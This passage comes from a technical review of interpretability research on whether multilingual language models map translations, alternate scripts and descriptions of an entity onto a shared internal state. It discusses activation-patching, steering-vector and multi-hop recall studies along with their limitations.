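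Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect in either case. The language heads and the meaning heads overlapped little, but each group was much the same across the 20 translation directions. Adding the average outputs of 1% of the heads from each group made Gemma 3 12B translate from a prompt with no instructions or examples about as well as it did when told to translate. Switching off the language heads during translation from English made the model mix several languages in one sentence. Without the meaning heads, it often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly.

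The vectors from the meaning heads also worked in other translation directions. Combining a vector for "answer in French" with a meaning vector from another language pair reduced quality only slightly, except with Wolof, which the model handles poorly. This suggests that the model doesn't use a separate procedure for each pair. But the vectors are averages over many sentences, so they represent the operation of translating rather than the content of any particular sentence. Like the function vectors that Fierro and colleagues moved between languages, they are indirect evidence about the states that translation acts on.

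In the other study, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched for attention heads that help a model repeat a multi-token word or name from earlier in the text. They found one group that copies the next token and another that attends to the last token of the word and seems to copy the meaning of the whole word. When they switched off the second group, Llama 2 7B got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When they switched off the first group, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat word for word.

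Feucht and colleagues also patched only the meaning heads between translation prompts, and concluded that these heads carry word meanings in a form that does not depend on the language. This test is narrower than the word patch because it leaves most of the network unpatched. Synonyms are closer to aliases than translations are, since synonyms are different strings within one language. Translations and synonyms depend on the same heads, which is some evidence for a common format, but a head can read two unrelated states, just as a neuron's key can match two unrelated vectors.

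### One word in two scripts

Hindi speakers often write their language in Roman letters, so a Hindi word can have two spellings that share no characters. The language, meaning and pronunciation stay the same. Such pairs are a useful intermediate case between a misspelling and an alias.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in the word patch. The source prompt asked Gemma 2 9B to translate a Hindi word, written either in its own script or in Roman letters, into Italian. The target prompt asked it to translate a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The researchers then compared how the probability of the source concept changed with the starting layer of the patch. The curves for the two scripts were nearly identical, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ, where 0 means not at all) of less than 0.01. Averaging over several Indian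 languages gave the same result.

The model evidently gets the same concept from both spellings. This rules out a lookup that needs one particular string, unless the model has an entry for each spelling, which is quite possible for common words because Romanised Hindi is widespread online. The experiment also compares the model's answers, not its internal states. Two unrelated states that both reliably lead to the Italian word would produce the same pair of curves. As in the original word patch, the experimenters overwrote all later layers, so the result does not show at which layer the two spellings reach the same state, if they do.

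Another observation hints at a closer connection between the scripts. When Saji and colleagues projected the states of late layers onto the vocabulary, pieces of the Romanised word often appeared before the word in its own script. For example, "aza" appeared for "darwaza", the Hindi word for "door". This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese. But the finding concerns the word the model is about to produce, while an alias test depends on how the model processes a name in its input.

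### Shared concepts during training

If models start with separate states for each language and merge them later, averaging should fail early in training and succeed later. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested this in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), using 398 nouns, including abstract ones, and 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at different points in its training. They averaged over dozens of language pairs (42 for a French-to-English prompt). They left out English and both languages of the target prompt, so the answer's own language no longer contributed to the mean, as it had in the original test.

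They also scored the complete word instead of its first token. A first-token score can't tell "organ" from the beginning of "organizer".

At most points in training and for most language pairs, the model translated an inserted multilingual mean state at least as well as it translated the same concept from an ordinary prompt. It could do this after seeing only a small part of its training text. For comparison, Körner and colleagues inserted states from prompts in which the model copied an English word. Early in training, these states worked best for English answers, but the mean did nearly as well. For Chinese and Russian answers, the mean did as well or better throughout. These results show little sign of a long period in which concepts are usable only within one language. But the first saved version had already processed about 48 billion tokens, so a brief period of this kind could have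 come earlier.

The result depends on the training data. OLMo-2 7B was trained almost entirely on English text, and in this model the English states did better than the multilingual mean, especially early in training. The mean improved later, perhaps because the model had by then been trained on more of the small amount of non-English text in its data.

An ordinary prompt is an easy baseline to match when the model translates poorly from the input language. EuroLLM has no Swahili in its training data and can hardly translate from it. Replacing the state of a Swahili word with an average from languages it can translate will improve the translation, regardless of how well the model processes Swahili. Accordingly, the input language of the target prompt made much less difference with the patch than without it.

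Native speakers who examined the answers found that some of the gains came from a change in the model's behaviour, even for languages it knows well. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model might answer "avocado", but with the mean state it answered "attorney", the expected word. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging favours the meaning the languages share. The model also tended to copy French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the mean state it answered "tower".

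These changes raise the score without making the model better at translating. They also explain why averaging over prompts in one language pair does not help, since "avocat" has the same ambiguity in every French prompt. Both a shared concept state and a vote among separate states would produce this pattern, so the improvement is weaker evidence for a shared state than Dumas and colleagues suggest. The main evidence for a shared state is that patching in the mean works at all.

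More of the wrong answers were partly right than completely wrong, such as a more general word ("drink" for "liquor") or a related one ("dress" for "skirt"). Patching also did worse with rare words. When translating rare words from French and Spanish, the model made more errors with the mean state than without any patch. The mean state seems to specify the general area of meaning reliably, but the exact concept less reliably when the word is rare.

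### From nouns to names

All the word patches in this section use common nouns, which differ from names in ways that matter for the subject state. Words for "book" appear in the model's training data in many contexts and languages, often in texts that are translations of each other. The data contains far fewer opportunities to connect Pelé's birth name with "Pelé".

Translation is also a weak test of the copied state. The state only has to identify a concept for the model to give the Chinese word for "book", but answering a question about Pelé's first club requires a state from which the model can retrieve that fact. Two names could lead to states that are good enough for translation but not for factual questions, for instance if the model recognises both only as the name of a Brazilian footballer. Answering "dress" for "skirt" is a minor error in a vocabulary test, but the equivalent error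 with names, "Maradona" for "Pelé", would be a failure to identify the person.

Some evidence suggests that models process names and nouns with similar mechanisms. Feucht and colleagues used the names of people and things from a collection of facts to find their meaning heads, and the same heads mattered for translating ordinary words. The calculations with "Athens" and "Beijing" also involve named places and a simple fact about each. Neither result shows that two names for one entity give access to the same facts.

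Repeating the translation test with names would often be too easy, because a name like Pelé is spelled the same in German, French and Italian. A more useful test would copy the state from the Russian or Chinese spelling of his name into an English sentence about another person, then ask the model where that person was born. Experiments with factual questions in several languages come closer to this.

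## Facts asked in different languages

Germany is "Alemania" in Spanish and "Германия" in Russian. A model that can name Germany's capital in all three languages may have one internal state for the country, or it may have learned the fact separately in each language. Fierro and colleagues tested this by moving parts of an English question into prompts in other languages.

The study compared English with ten other languages in three multilingual models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5 (3.7 billion). The facts come from mParaRel, a dataset that combines Wikidata facts with sentence templates in 45 languages and has several wordings for each relation. A fact counted for a language only if the model completed at least one wording correctly in that language. For EuroLLM, this left 2,332 facts in English, 1,790 in Arabic and 1,680 in Russian, but only 308 in Korean.

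### An English question applied to "Alemania"

Each patch copies the state at the last token of an English prompt to the last token of another prompt, at the same layer. The three set-ups differ in what the two prompts have in common:

| What differs | English source prompt | Target prompt | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" |
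| Language and subject | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | "Berlin" |
| Language and relation | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" | "París" |

When both prompts are in English, the model normally answers the source prompt with "Paris" and the target prompt with "German". "Berlin" answers a question that is in neither prompt. The model can produce it only if the copied state carries the operation "name the capital" and later layers apply it to Germany, which only the target prompt mentions. At that depth, the copied state is a function vector. Copying a state from a higher layer produces "Paris" instead, because that state already contains the answer.

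The Spanish prompt is about Germany, whose capital is spelled "Berlín" in Spanish, so "Berlin" without the accent is an English answer about a country named only in the Spanish prompt. The copied state has determined the operation and the output language, while "Alemania" has supplied the country. If the state had contained the answer but not the language, the model would have written "París". Answers like "París" appeared in fewer than 9% of pairs for every model and language.

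The last set-up separates the operation from the output language. The answer "París" gives the capital, as the English prompt requires, but in Spanish. EuroLLM gave this kind of answer in 62% of Russian pairs and 53% of Arabic pairs, so in this model the operation reaches the last token before the output language does. Such answers were rare in mT5 (at most 6%). Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's decoder does not need to collect the operation and the language in stages, because it can read the finished states of the input at every layer.

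When XGLM or EuroLLM processed a prompt in another language, copying in a middle-layer state from an English prompt about the same relation usually lowered the probability of the right answer in the target language little, if at all. For some languages, the English state made that answer more probable than the original state did.

### Names with no tokens in common

These experiments never replace the state at "Alemania", so they are only indirect evidence that it is independent of language. The evidence would be weaker if they covered only Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs in which the patch led to an English answer about the target prompt's subject, such as "Berlin" for "Alemania".

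| Target language | EuroLLM | XGLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2% | 26.0% | 21.5% |
| Turkish | 25.4% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| Vietnamese | 16.1% | 34.4% | 20.2% |
| Russian | 63.5% | 51.4% | 36.1% |
| Arabic | 65.7% | 39.5% | 31.9% |

In all three models, the English operation worked more often on Russian and Arabic names than on Spanish ones. Shared tokens can't explain this result, because names in Cyrillic or Arabic script share no letters with their English forms. It is unclear why the rates are lower for languages in Latin script.

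Token-keyed lookup could still explain these answers. The model already knew every target fact in the target language, so "Германия" could have its own entry, learned from Russian text, that contains the capital. This explanation would also require later layers to translate the Russian answer into English.

A stricter version of the test would use facts that the model gives correctly in English but not in Russian. If the English operation still produced the right answer from the Russian name, the Russian name would have to lead to something the model learned under the English name.

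### English answers in the middle layers

A conversion step of this kind seems to exist. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. At each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they projected the state at the last prompt token onto the vocabulary and checked how high the right answer ranked, both in English and in the language of the question.

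When the model answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and was on average the top word at layer 21. The answer in the question's own language overtook it only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues propose that the model recalls facts through an English-centred mechanism and then translates the answer.

Only 21.3% of the examples had a correct final answer. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first.

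The model was better at translation than these failures suggest. Asked directly to translate the answers into the target language, it got 56.1% right. Lu and colleagues therefore computed the difference between its average state when translating and its average state when recalling facts:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{translation}} - \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{recall}}.$$

They added this vector to the last token at layer 21 during recall. Among cases where the model had found the right English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.56% to 67.74%.

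To correct the other kind of error, they averaged the last-token states from prompts that contained five solved examples, doubled the result, and added it at layer 3. The two vectors together raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Fine-tuning the model and putting the five examples in the prompt each gave higher accuracy overall.

Lu and colleagues did not patch the subject state, but these repairs still give evidence about it. Each vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the religion of Thailand or the instrument of a particular musician. If adding it corrects an answer about a name in Japanese, the model could probably already get the fact from that name. The vector could also help by making the model more likely to name any religion, since a common religion will often be right. Counting how many corrected answers were the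 most frequent ones would show how much this matters.

The evidence that models translate the subject into English is much weaker than the evidence that they translate the answer out of English. Lu and colleagues report that about 13% of subject tokens also turn into English in intermediate layers, but they doubt that projections onto the vocabulary are reliable so early in the network. They leave open how subject enrichment works for names in other languages. A model could have an English answer at the end of the prompt even if its subject state is not English.

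### Errors in the last layers

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, place the failures later than Lu and colleagues do. They built KLAR, a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of them and BLOOM-560M in seven. They scored whole answers rather than first tokens, which are the same for "South America" and "Antarctica" in Chinese.

In both models, the rank of the right answer improved in the middle layers even when the final answer was wrong. The wrong answer overtook it only near the final layer. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto".

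Differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with the result that most errors arise before the English answer appears. Wang and colleagues analysed questions that the model answered correctly in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all errors, which probably include many facts the model doesn't know in any language. The two studies also used different models. In addition, the right answer's average rank can improve in the middle layers even if it stays far from the top in many individual cases.

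To repair the last layers, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single linear function,

$$f(h_n) = Wh_n + b,$$

which maps the state $h_n$ at layer 30 of LLaMA2, or layer 21 of BLOOM, straight to the final state. They fitted one function per language on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Translating the question into English with Google Translate and the answer back again did much worse, at 53.9% and 28.0%.

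A simple function of a late state can therefore recover some of the answers that the model's last layers lose. The repair doesn't change the subject state, so the subject state can't have caused those errors.

Wang and colleagues also compared states across languages directly, and the average cosine similarity between English and the other languages reached about 0.8 in the middle layers. But these states come from the end of the prompt, and every prompt ended with "The answer is:" or a translation of it. In the early layers, the similarity was almost as high for two different facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, so it mostly reflected the question. Pairs about the same fact became clearly more similar than pairs about different facts only from layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM.

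Their consistency scores weakly suggest that spelling matters. The overlap in LLaMA2's correct answers was 62% between Chinese and English but 71% between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. It was 78% between Russian and English and 84% between Russian and Ukrainian, which both use Cyrillic. Shared tokens in names could explain this pattern, but so could training texts that cover similar topics. To separate the two explanations, one could compare names spelled the same in both languages with names spelled differently.

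### English states that correct other languages

A more direct way to test for a common format is to copy the model's state from an English prompt into the same prompt in another language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, such as Italian. They copied the state at the last or second-to-last token of the English prompt into the Italian version, one layer at a time.

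On 148 Italian questions about reading passages, copying the layer 14 state from the matching English question into the second-to-last position corrected 68.9% of the answers. As a control, copying the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter corrected about 28%, which was 41.2 percentage points less. The two would have worked equally well if the copied state contained only the correct letter.

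The state must therefore have carried something about the content of the question that the model could use in an Italian prompt. But the tasks test language understanding, not factual recall. The passage contains the information needed for the answer, and the model has processed the passage before it reaches the patched position, so the experiment can't show whether an Italian name retrieves the same stored facts as an English one.

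Ravisankar and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to answer a question correctly in another language when its internal states for that question are closer to those for the English version. They found this pattern in 30 of 33 comparisons, but it was statistically significant in only eight.

### Shared neurons and misdirected attention

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions that require two facts, such as what the capital of actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" when asked in English and "Toronto" when asked in Italian.

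They used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching to find the neurons and attention heads that mattered most, over 100 questions per language. Many of the neurons were the same across languages, including one in layer 21 that responded to the United States and one in layer 24 that responded to Washington. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were common to English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Anna Faris example, the same head attended to the neurons for America in English and to those for Canada in Italian. Strongly amplifying the America neurons and reversing the Canada neurons in the Italian run changed the answer to "Washington".

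Sun and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is shared and that attention fails to reach it. Their example fits this well because "Anna Faris" is the same string in both languages, so the problem can't be a missing entry for a foreign name. But for the same reason, the example is no evidence that two different names lead to the same state.

The shared neurons are also in a different part of the network from the subject state. The neurons for America and Washington are in the last third of the model's 28 layers, while nearly all the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5. The late neurons probably represent the intermediate or final answer. It would be useful to know whether the same early neurons respond to an entity's name in Arabic and English. The case study of Paris suggests that some do.

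Sun and colleagues tried to fix this by training only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Japanese and from 15.3% to 18.6% on average over eight languages. The gains in languages without training examples suggest a shared mechanism. However, training the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

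### Neutral, English-like or separate

These results leave room for three descriptions of the subject state:

- **A neutral state.** The names of Germany in all languages lead to one state, and no language has a special role in it.
- **An English-like state.** The names lead to one state, but it is the state that the English name produces. Other languages have to reach it and sometimes fall short.
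- **Separate states.** Each language has its own state for Germany, and later layers can use all of them.

The debate over whether a model's internal states are language-neutral or English-like relies largely on projecting those states onto the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues identified the language of the ten highest-ranked words at each layer. In LLaMA2, whose training data is 89.7% English, English words dominated the upper-middle layers whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, whose training data is 31.3% English, the words came from a mixture of mostly Latin-script languages, including French, Spanish and German. The tilt toward English therefore seems to depend on the training data and not to be inherent in such models.

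Even in LLaMA2, a projection finds only the nearest words in the output vocabulary. Because so much of the training data is English, English words may be nearest to a state that is otherwise language-neutral. Wang and colleagues describe the middle layers as a concept space with a bias towards English, which falls between the two descriptions.

Patches between other pairs of languages would be a better test of whether the state is neutral or English-like. If it is neutral, copying from French into Korean should work as well as copying from English into Korean, provided the model knows the facts as well in French as in English. If it is English-like, English should be the best source even then. Fierro and colleagues and Ravisankar and colleagues always copied from English, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

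The third description, separate states, may look wasteful, but models that have never shared any training can have surprisingly compatible states. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used small models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and training texts. From the states for translated sentences, they computed the rotation $R$ that best maps the English model's states $x_i$ to another model's states $y_i$:

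$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert Rx_i - y_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

A rotation can't stretch or bend the states, so it can match one model's states to the other's only if the two models already arrange meanings similarly. After rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation.

They then took the English model's states at the end of a country name such as "France", rotated them, and patched them into another language's model at a different country's name in a question about capitals. The patch covered every layer from a chosen starting point upwards. It counted as a success if the log-probability of the source country's capital rose, so random changes should succeed about half the time. The success rate was 66–85% for German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. Patching in a model's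 own states for the source country succeeded 76–98% of the time, while unrotated English states did worse than chance.

This experiment patches a subject state directly from one language into another, but it also patches between models. The measure is lenient, because a small rise counts even if the model still gives its old answer. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer for each language after seeing which worked well. A rotated state from a third country would have been a stricter control than the random vectors they used, because any country's state might make capitals in general more likely. Still, the rotation came from ordinary sentences and worked on country names without adjustment. In tests between English and German, it also did better than random vectors on six other relations, although three of those sets were too small to be conclusive.

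Inside one multilingual model, a similar arrangement would let later layers use states that have nothing in common. Suppose $e$ is the state for "Germany", $r = Re$ is the state for "Германия", and the English and Russian states lie in parts of the space at right angles to each other. A matrix $W$ extracts the capital, $We = a$, and ignores everything outside the English part. The reverse rotation $R^\top$ turns the Russian part back into the English part. Because rotations preserve right angles, it also moves $e$ out of the English part, to where $W$ ignores it, so $WR^\top e = 0$. The combined matrix

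$$V = W + WR^\top$$

then gives

$$Ve = We + 0 = a \quad\text{and}\quad Vr = 0 + WR^\top Re = We = a.$$

The same operation works on both names although $e$ and $r$ are at right angles. One rotation serves the whole language, so the model doesn't have to learn a separate one for each country. Such a model would give the same results that Fierro and colleagues found. We don't know whether real models do this. The high similarities in the middle layers give some reason to doubt it, but they were measured at the end of the prompt, not at the names.

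### Patching the name itself

An obvious experiment is to copy the state at the end of "Германия" (Russian for "Germany") into "The capital of France is" in one multilingual model, and see whether the answer changes to "Berlin". No published study appears to report such a test on factual questions with states from other entities as controls.

The nearest result within a single model comes from Gopal and colleagues, who asked a model whether two names belong to the same person. They copied the state at the second name from an English question into the same question in Marathi. When the English question had the names in Latin letters, the patch raised the margin for "yes" by 6.26, about as much as a state from a Marathi question with Latin names (5.97). When it had them in Devanagari, the margin changed by only 0.11.

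The form of the name therefore affected the copied state much more than the language of the question, which made little difference. The state at the second name also reflects a comparison of the two names, so this is not clean evidence about a person's identity. But it makes it unlikely that Qwen2.5-7B treats all written forms of a name alike. With Marathi questions, the model accepted 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters and only 8.5% in Devanagari.

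A familiar spelling seems to matter more than the alphabet. Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic schemes, which reproduced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. The conversion shortened the names from an average of 16.5 tokens to about 8 to 10 but did not reliably improve the answers. A model that recognised names by their sound, or by something close to it, should have improved. This result is expected if the model has to learn each string separately, which is consistent with both token-keyed lookup and many-to-one lookup.

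Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, swap the name in the text instead of in the network. They replace "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" with its Arabic or Tamil name and leave the rest in English. The question stays the same, so a different answer must come from the name. These mixed prompts would be good sources for a patch because the words before the name would be the same for both languages.

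Before such a patch, the facts need to be sorted by whether the model can translate their subjects and answers. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tests the two separately, for example by checking whether a model gives "United Kingdom" for the country's Japanese name. If the model can't translate the subject, a failed patch may only mean that it doesn't recognise the name. If it can't translate the answer, the fault may lie in the output. Körner and colleagues add that concept patching also needs an output language aligned with the shared space. Names need particular attention because in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B could not recall newly memorised facts in another language when the entity's name was different there.

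The most informative cases would be facts that the model gives for "Germany" but not for "Германия", even though it can translate the name. If the internal state for "Германия" produced the right answer when placed in an English prompt, the information was available from the Russian name, but the model failed to use it when asked in Russian. If only the internal state for "Germany" worked, the Russian name would lack something that the English name provides.

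## Descriptions that do not contain the name

"The singer of 'Superstition'" refers to Stevie Wonder but shares no token with his name, so a key in an early MLP that matches "Stevie" and "Wonder" won't respond to it. It is also much less plausible that the model stores a separate entry for each description than for each alias or translation, because one entity has so many descriptions. A musician with fifty well-known songs has fifty descriptions of this form alone, and a newly written description can't have an entry. If a description still leads to the state that the name produces, the model must have inferred who it refers to.

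But the tokens of the song's title can match keys of their own. Subject enrichment adds associated words to a name's state, such as "Marvel" for "Iron Man", so the state at the end of "Superstition" may contain "Stevie Wonder" only as a fact about the song. Finding the singer's name there is not enough to show that the state represents him.

### Objects described without their names

Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment with object descriptions covered 200 concrete nouns in Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each noun had a new description written by language-model agents, a paraphrase of that description and, in 177 cases, a dictionary definition. A check found no object's name in any of the new descriptions.

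The prompt gave a description and ended with "This object is called". There were three measures:

1. **Similarity.** This compares the state at "called" with the state at the end of the object's name in a sentence without the description. The right name competes with ten control names that are about as familiar to the model and have about as many tokens.
2. **Read-out.** The state goes into a second prompt designed to make the model reveal what it contains. The same control names compete with the right one.
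3. **Patching.** States from the description run go into a naming prompt that has no real description. The result is the change in the log-probability of the object's name, relative to the control patches described earlier.

The first two measures use the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right name comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. With eleven candidates, chance is

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{11}\right)\approx 0.27.$$

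Under a rule set before the main measurements, each combination had to beat the controls on patching at some layer in the first three quarters of the network, and succeed on either similarity or the read-out within two layers of that layer. All nine combinations passed on patching and similarity, while the read-out stayed near chance. The table shows the results for the newly written descriptions. Its last three columns show how many times more probable an object's name was, on average, with its own description than with that of a closely related object.

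| Model | Best similarity score | Best read-out score | All description tokens, halfway | "Called" only, halfway | "Called" only, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.76 | 0.29 | 3.8 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 21 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.30 | 47 | 0.82 | 72 |

Halfway through the models, patching "called" alone made the right name only 6–16% more probable even when compared with unrelated objects.

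Patching all the description's tokens did much better, but it comes close to copying the description itself. "Called" can attend to the copied states in every layer above the patch, so the patched run lacks little except the information that would have reached later tokens in the lower layers. The model can therefore work out the name after the patch by combining information that no single state contained in full.

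The large effects of patching "called" at three quarters of the depth do not show that any earlier state represented the object. "Called" is the last token of the prompt, and by that depth its state is already being used to predict the name. Copying a state that already contains the next word will make that word more probable in any case. Neither patch copied only the state at the last token of the description, which would be the closest counterpart to a subject state.

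Similarity is better evidence of a common representation. Between about half and three quarters of the networks' depth, it identified the right name better than projecting the same state onto the vocabulary did, so it measures more than the word the model is about to produce. Removing the directions most closely tied to the name's tokens lowered the best score in Phi-3-mini only from 0.91 to 0.89. The scores also did not differ significantly between objects the models named correctly and matched objects they failed to name, but with only 15 to 34 pairs per model, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

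Different descriptions of one object also led to similar states. When Cárdenas Piepereit compared each description with the paraphrases for all 200 objects, the right paraphrase had an average reciprocal rank of 0.70 to 0.86, depending on the model. The tokens' input vectors alone gave 0.26 to 0.33. Similarity scores don't show that the models use what the states have in common.

### The mother of the singer of "Superstition"

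Two-step questions extend the evidence to named people and places. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. He is the bridge entity, the unnamed entity that connects the two facts.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested 45,595 such prompts on three LLaMA-2 models. They projected the state at the end of the description onto the vocabulary and measured the probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. They then checked whether this probability was higher with "Superstition" in the prompt than with another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

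In the smaller model, this peak was in the last layer, where the projection is the model's prediction of the next word. Text that mentions "the singer of 'Superstition'" often continues with the singer's name, so a high score in that layer is weak evidence about a subject state. Changing the song also can't separate the effect of the singer from that of the song's other associations.

Changing the relation is a better control, because "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" mentions the same song. With this change, the figures were 63% for the smaller model (at layer 20) and 76% for the larger, so the models combined the relation with the song at least some of the time.

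To test the second step, Yang and colleagues changed the description's state slightly in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie", then checked whether the model's predictions moved toward those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 61–65% of cases at the best layer, and larger models did no better. The measure records only the direction of movement, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Results varied widely by type of fact. For presidents of countries identified by their national anthems, the first step succeeded in 92–100% of cases.

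Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found the bridge entity much earlier. They built 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and excluded those that a model could answer without the song or without the relation. They inserted the state at the end of "Imagine" into a separate prompt that makes the model describe an entity. Across six models, the output named the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases. For questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the output first named the bridge entity when the state came from layer 8 on average, while the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 17.

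The same kind of read-out stayed near chance for everyday objects. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Biran and colleagues inserted each state into every layer of the second prompt, generated three outputs each time and counted any success. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted it only into the matching layer and scored the first token. The states also came from different positions: Biran and colleagues took them from the end of the description, and Cárdenas Piepereit took them from "called". Reading out "John Lennon" at "Imagine" could also mean only that the model associates him with the song.

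Biran and colleagues' strongest evidence that timing matters comes from back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt. They tested it on questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. Back-patching the state at the end of the description corrected the answers to 32–66% of these questions, depending on the model. An answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some successes may be luck. The results still suggest that a model can form a usable state from a description too late for the layers that would normally look up the next fact.

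### California in a question about Dallas

A more direct test replaces the bridge entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin", although the prompt does not name the bridge entity, Texas.

They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. They labelled the features from the texts that activate them, and traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in the real model weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged.

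They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the model can use an intermediate representation of a state that neither prompt names. The Oakland prompt's answer was also "Sacramento", but the inserted features were those for California, not those that promote the capital's name. The main weakness is that this is a case study, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, and needed stronger interventions to insert places that are not US states.

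The more important limit for the question about names is that the experiment took the California features from another description, not from a prompt containing the word "California". Their label suggests that they also respond to that word. The experiment shows that two descriptions can use compatible representations, but not whether the name produces the same representation.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found similar compatibility between prompts that identify a country through different kinds of clue, such as a university or a city. In one test, the experimenters copied the output of a small group of attention heads from a university prompt into a city prompt whose correct answer was the country's capital. The capital of the university's country was then among the model's top ten answers in more than 73% of cases. Counting any top-ten answer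 is lenient, and the experimenters copied the output at the last token of the prompt, not at the end of the clue.

### Later, elsewhere or only for some facts

If a patch from a description failed, a defender of the abstract-state account could argue that the model resolves descriptions in later layers than names, or at another position. The middle-layer states at the end of the description might then differ from those for the name, even if the model eventually reaches the same representation.

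A model takes several layers to interpret a long phrase, so a delay is to be expected. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read out the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The output described Wales in layers 1 to 3 and the title of princess in layers 4 and 5. It did not describe Diana until layer 6. Similarly, the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" probably represents the song at first.

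The best evidence for another token position comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They projected GPT-J's state at the last token of two-step questions onto the vocabulary. The bridge entity, which these questions describe but do not name, was most prominent in layers 15–17, and the answer in layers 21–24. When a question named the entity directly, the entity had no such peak at that position. Reducing the bridge entity's score in layers 17–19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while doing the same to an irrelevant word had no clear effect.

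Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that a model looks up a fact about a named entity in early MLPs at the name, but in later MLPs at the end of the prompt when the entity is only implied. This need not conflict with the early read-outs at the description. Biran and colleagues could also read the bridge entity at the last token in 25–75% of cases, in later layers than at the description.

Evidence from small models trained on artificial facts suggests a deeper difference between names and descriptions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on facts of the form $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$, where relation $r_1$ leads from entity $e_1$ to entity $e_2$. Each pair $(e_1, r_1)$ is in effect a description of $e_2$. A two-step question adds another relation:

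$$(e_1, r_1, r_2) \rightarrow e_3.$$

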